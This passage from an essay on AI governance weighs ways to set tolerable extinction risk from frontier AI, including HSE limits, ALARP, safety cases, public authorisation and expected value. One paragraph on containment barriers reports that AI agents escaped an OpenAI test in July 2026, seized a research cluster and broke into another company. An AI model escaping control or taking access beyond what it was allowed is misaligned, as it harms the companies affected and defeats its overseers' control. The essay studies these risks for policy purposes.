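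Safety regulators use numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. For a member of the public, that limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. A risk below about one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk between the two for the sake of its benefits if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means the company must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

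A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction exposes everyone to the same chance of death, which is ten times the limit for the public. It would only just be tolerable for workers, whose limit is 1 in 1,000. At that level, a company has to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites. The limits are guidelines, and HSE notes that they rarely decide a case because most British industries are far safer than the limits require. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year.

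The method also limits how much a company must do to reduce a risk, which the Guiding Principles do not. If the yearly chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths a year. Halving that chance would save four expected lives a year, worth $4 million if each life is valued at $1 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the developer would have to spend up to $40 million a year on that precaution. If the chance were one in 1,000, the same calculation would justify spending trillions of dollars.

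*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes using ALARP to handle the seemingly infinite severity of existential catastrophe, which could otherwise make any risk look unacceptable. This is reasonable for risks below the upper limit, but a developer cannot use ALARP to justify a risk above it, however expensive the next precaution would be.

The individual limit is too lenient for extinction risk, though. It would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, or 800,000 expected deaths. If ten developers each imposed the maximum risk, everyone alive would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. The limit works for factories because few people live close enough to face a risk near the maximum.

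HSE has a second limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. One common way to extend this limit is to lower the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. For 1,000 deaths the limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year, so an AI system with a 1% yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people would be 1,000 times over it. For eight billion deaths it would be 1 in 800 billion. No developer could reasonably be asked to prove a risk that low, which is thousands of times lower than the yearly chance of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, about 1 in 100 million. HSE intended the criterion for industrial sites and warns against applying it to very different risks. A limit for extinction would have to lie somewhere between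 the figures for 1,000 and eight billion deaths, and industrial practice does not show where.

### If nobody can measure the risk

Critics can object that all these limits are useless because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and aircraft fly enough hours for investigators to notice if the estimates are badly wrong. An AI developer, by contrast, would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10,000.

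Nuclear engineers deal with a similar problem by estimating the chance that each part of a plant will fail. A developer could do the same for its safeguards. If a system has to get past three independent barriers to escape, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in a year, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But a system clever enough to defeat the first barrier may well defeat the others. If each later barrier then fails half the time, the total chance is 1 in 400. In July 2026 the agents that got out of OpenAI's test also took control of a research cluster and broke into another company, so a developer can't safely assume that its barriers will fail independently.

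*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses using risk estimates to inform a decision but not determine it.

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. If a frontier developer had to produce one, a regulator could challenge the weakest step in its argument, for example by asking why it treats the three barriers as independent. If the developer could not answer, it would have to limit the model or leave it off, so uncertainty would count against the developer, as it does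 under strong precaution.

This need not stop all AI development. Developers can often show that a weaker model lacks some ability it would need to escape, and then they need no estimate for the later steps. The burden would rightly be heaviest for models that have the ability.

When experts' estimates of a risk range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, a regulator has to decide which to use. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes one answer from decision theory, which is that people who cannot assign a precise probability may decide as if the odds were unfavourable. A regulator who did this would use 1 in 1,000 and refuse permission. The drawback is that the most pessimistic expert would control every decision, so a regulator should at least ask how each expert reached their estimate.

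### Asking permission

In the 1970s, HSE studied the danger that oil and chemical installations posed to the residents of Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once improvements had been made. HSE later used that judgement to set its limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents with many deaths. The limit therefore comes from a political decision, informed by engineers, about what risk to accept.

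The argument for public authorisation is that a company has no standing to decide which risks other people should bear, so it has a duty to ask them. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want regulators to set the tolerable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes, and developers to put development on hold if their safeguards cannot keep risk within that level. This answers Türk's complaint about companies choosing risks for the world. It also depends less on precise probabilities, since a legislature can knowingly accept a danger that nobody fully understands, much as a patient can agree to experimental surgery.

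Governments can authorise the wrong things. The UN Working Group found that they approve arms exports to protect jobs and alliances, and they might license a dangerous model to stay ahead of a rival country. One country's permit would also expose people in other countries to the danger. Only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, for example, so most of the people exposed by a US permit would live elsewhere.

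The International Law Commission has a partial answer to this second problem. An earlier Commission draft barred hazardous activities unless the state where they take place authorised them first. The 2001 articles give other states that might be harmed a right to help design the precautions, but no veto. Kenya's government could question an American developer's safety case but could not block the release. A veto for every government would probably stop all frontier development. The moratorium's signatories might welcome that, but the leading AI powers would not accept it.

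A developer that wants permission now may have no institution to ask. California requires developers to file reports but does not license their models. Campos and colleagues say developers in this position should consult the public and justify any departure from the norms of other industries, but the developer would still be deciding for everyone. If developers have a duty to get permission, they should wait until some institution can give it.

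### Counting everyone who might ever live

Expected value gives the simplest account of why extinction is worse than other disasters. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, and the right choice is the option with the highest total. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2013 that even a small probability of existential catastrophe "could be highly practically significant". He calculated that if 10 million billion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

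This captures what Parfit thought was at stake in the last 1% of deaths, which the rights of living people largely leave out.

Weighing expected future lives lets tiny probabilities dominate everything else. If the future is large enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it outweighs any number of certain deaths today. A developer could use the same arithmetic to defend a reckless release. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, and 100 trillion people would otherwise live, the expected loss is 100,000 future lives. But if the developer argues that the model will also help prevent pandemics and so cut the risk of extinction by two in a billion, the release has a net expected gain of 100,000 lives. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely, so the result depends on guesses.

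Ignoring very small probabilities also causes problems. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory that rules out gambling on tiny chances of enormous gains must sometimes recommend passing up a huge gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, or else rank options inconsistently. A defender of expected value can reasonably say that every theory has trouble here. But for a regulator, it matters that outsiders can check the figures, and they have a better chance of checking whether a barrier works than how many people will live in the next million years.

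### One release, different verdicts

Most of these approaches give the same answer at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, because no plausible benefit would be large enough to justify the risk and it exceeds HSE's limit. Their answers differ when the risk is lower.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer has finished a model that would help doctors save 100,000 lives a year. The best estimate is that releasing it would create a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction each year, which equals about 80,000 expected deaths a year. Three more months of containment work would halve that chance and cost $2 billion.

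Nearly every approach favours doing the work first. The work saves 40,000 expected lives in each year of use. The delay causes a one-time loss of about 25,000 lives, because patients have to wait. If each life is valued at $1 million, the benefit is $40 billion in the first full year and the total cost is $27 billion, so the work is clearly practicable. Strict liability is the exception, since it gives the developer no financial reason to wait.

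Once the work is finished, the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 200,000.

| Ground for the duty | May the developer now release the model? |
|---|---|
| Guiding Principles | Unclear: it must reduce the risk as far as possible and cannot offset it with the lives saved |
| Weak precaution | Yes, if no other cost-effective safeguard is available |
| Strong precaution | Not until it proves that the model is safe enough |
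| Strict liability | Yes, but it must pay for any harm |
| International Law Commission's articles | Yes, if its government has taken all appropriate measures to minimise the risk |
| HSE's limit for one person | Yes, if no further precaution is reasonably practicable |
| HSE's limit for many deaths, extended to extinction | No |
| Public authorisation | Only with permission |
| Expected value, living people only | Yes: 100,000 lives saved against 40,000 expected deaths |
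| Expected value, with 100 trillion future people | No, unless the model reduces other extinction risks by at least as much |

The two expected-value rows use the same method but give different results because they count different people. HSE's two limits give different results because one protects each individual and the other concerns the size of the disaster. A developer free to choose among these approaches could find one to support almost any decision, which is a good reason to set the approach by law.

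The table also leaves out who benefits. If the new treatments reached everyone equally, the model would lower each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 80,000 on average, more than the 1 in 200,000 it adds. If they reached only the richest billion people, they would lower each of those people's risk by 1 in 10,000, while the other seven billion would bear the added risk without any benefit. The totals for living people would be the same in both cases. Under Hansson's rule, the developer would have to justify the release to someone among the seven billion, and it could not do so by pointing to lives saved among the richest billion.

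### Rights for the reason, engineering for the method

HSE already combines several of these approaches. It says its upper limit is based on equity, which starts from the premise that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". Below the limit, it mainly compares costs with benefits, and at every level it expects companies to follow good technical practice. In 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

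A similar design for frontier AI would start from each person's right to life. A public authority would set one limit for the risk to any individual and a stricter one for mass death. Developers would have to submit a safety case before a dangerous training run or release, and reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable. The authority could refuse permission, and people outside the company could challenge the safety case. Strict liability would cover any harm that still occurred.

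One could build most of this without mentioning rights. An engineer can check whether a barrier holds without a theory of rights. A legislature could adopt the same limits because voters are afraid, and the Canvey Island figure shows that a useful limit can come from a political judgement. The right to life also doesn't determine the exact number, since nothing in it shows that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is tolerable and 1 in 9,000 is not.

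The upper limit on risk is harder to explain without rights. HSE observes that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no such limit, so a profitable enough model could justify any danger to a small enough group. A rule that each person is owed some protection, whatever others stand to gain, is a right in substance even if legislators call it a safety standard. The right also gives people a claim to have the rule enforced. A government that relaxes the limit to attract a developer then owes them a justification, which a court may be able to demand, whereas it could change a mere policy without owing them one.

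Safety regulators also protect a particular public, and HSE's limits reflect what British society will tolerate. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction as a resident of San Francisco but has no vote in Britain or the United States. A developer maximizing expected value would count the farmer's life equally but could still trade it for gains elsewhere. A human right gives the farmer the same minimum protection as everyone else.

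But individual rights do not explain the stricter limit for mass death, because each person's chance of dying can be the same whether a danger would kill people one at a time or all at once. The combination still needs rights to protect each person, but a legislature that wants to do more to prevent extinction than to prevent an equal number of expected deaths needs a further reason, such as the value of future lives.
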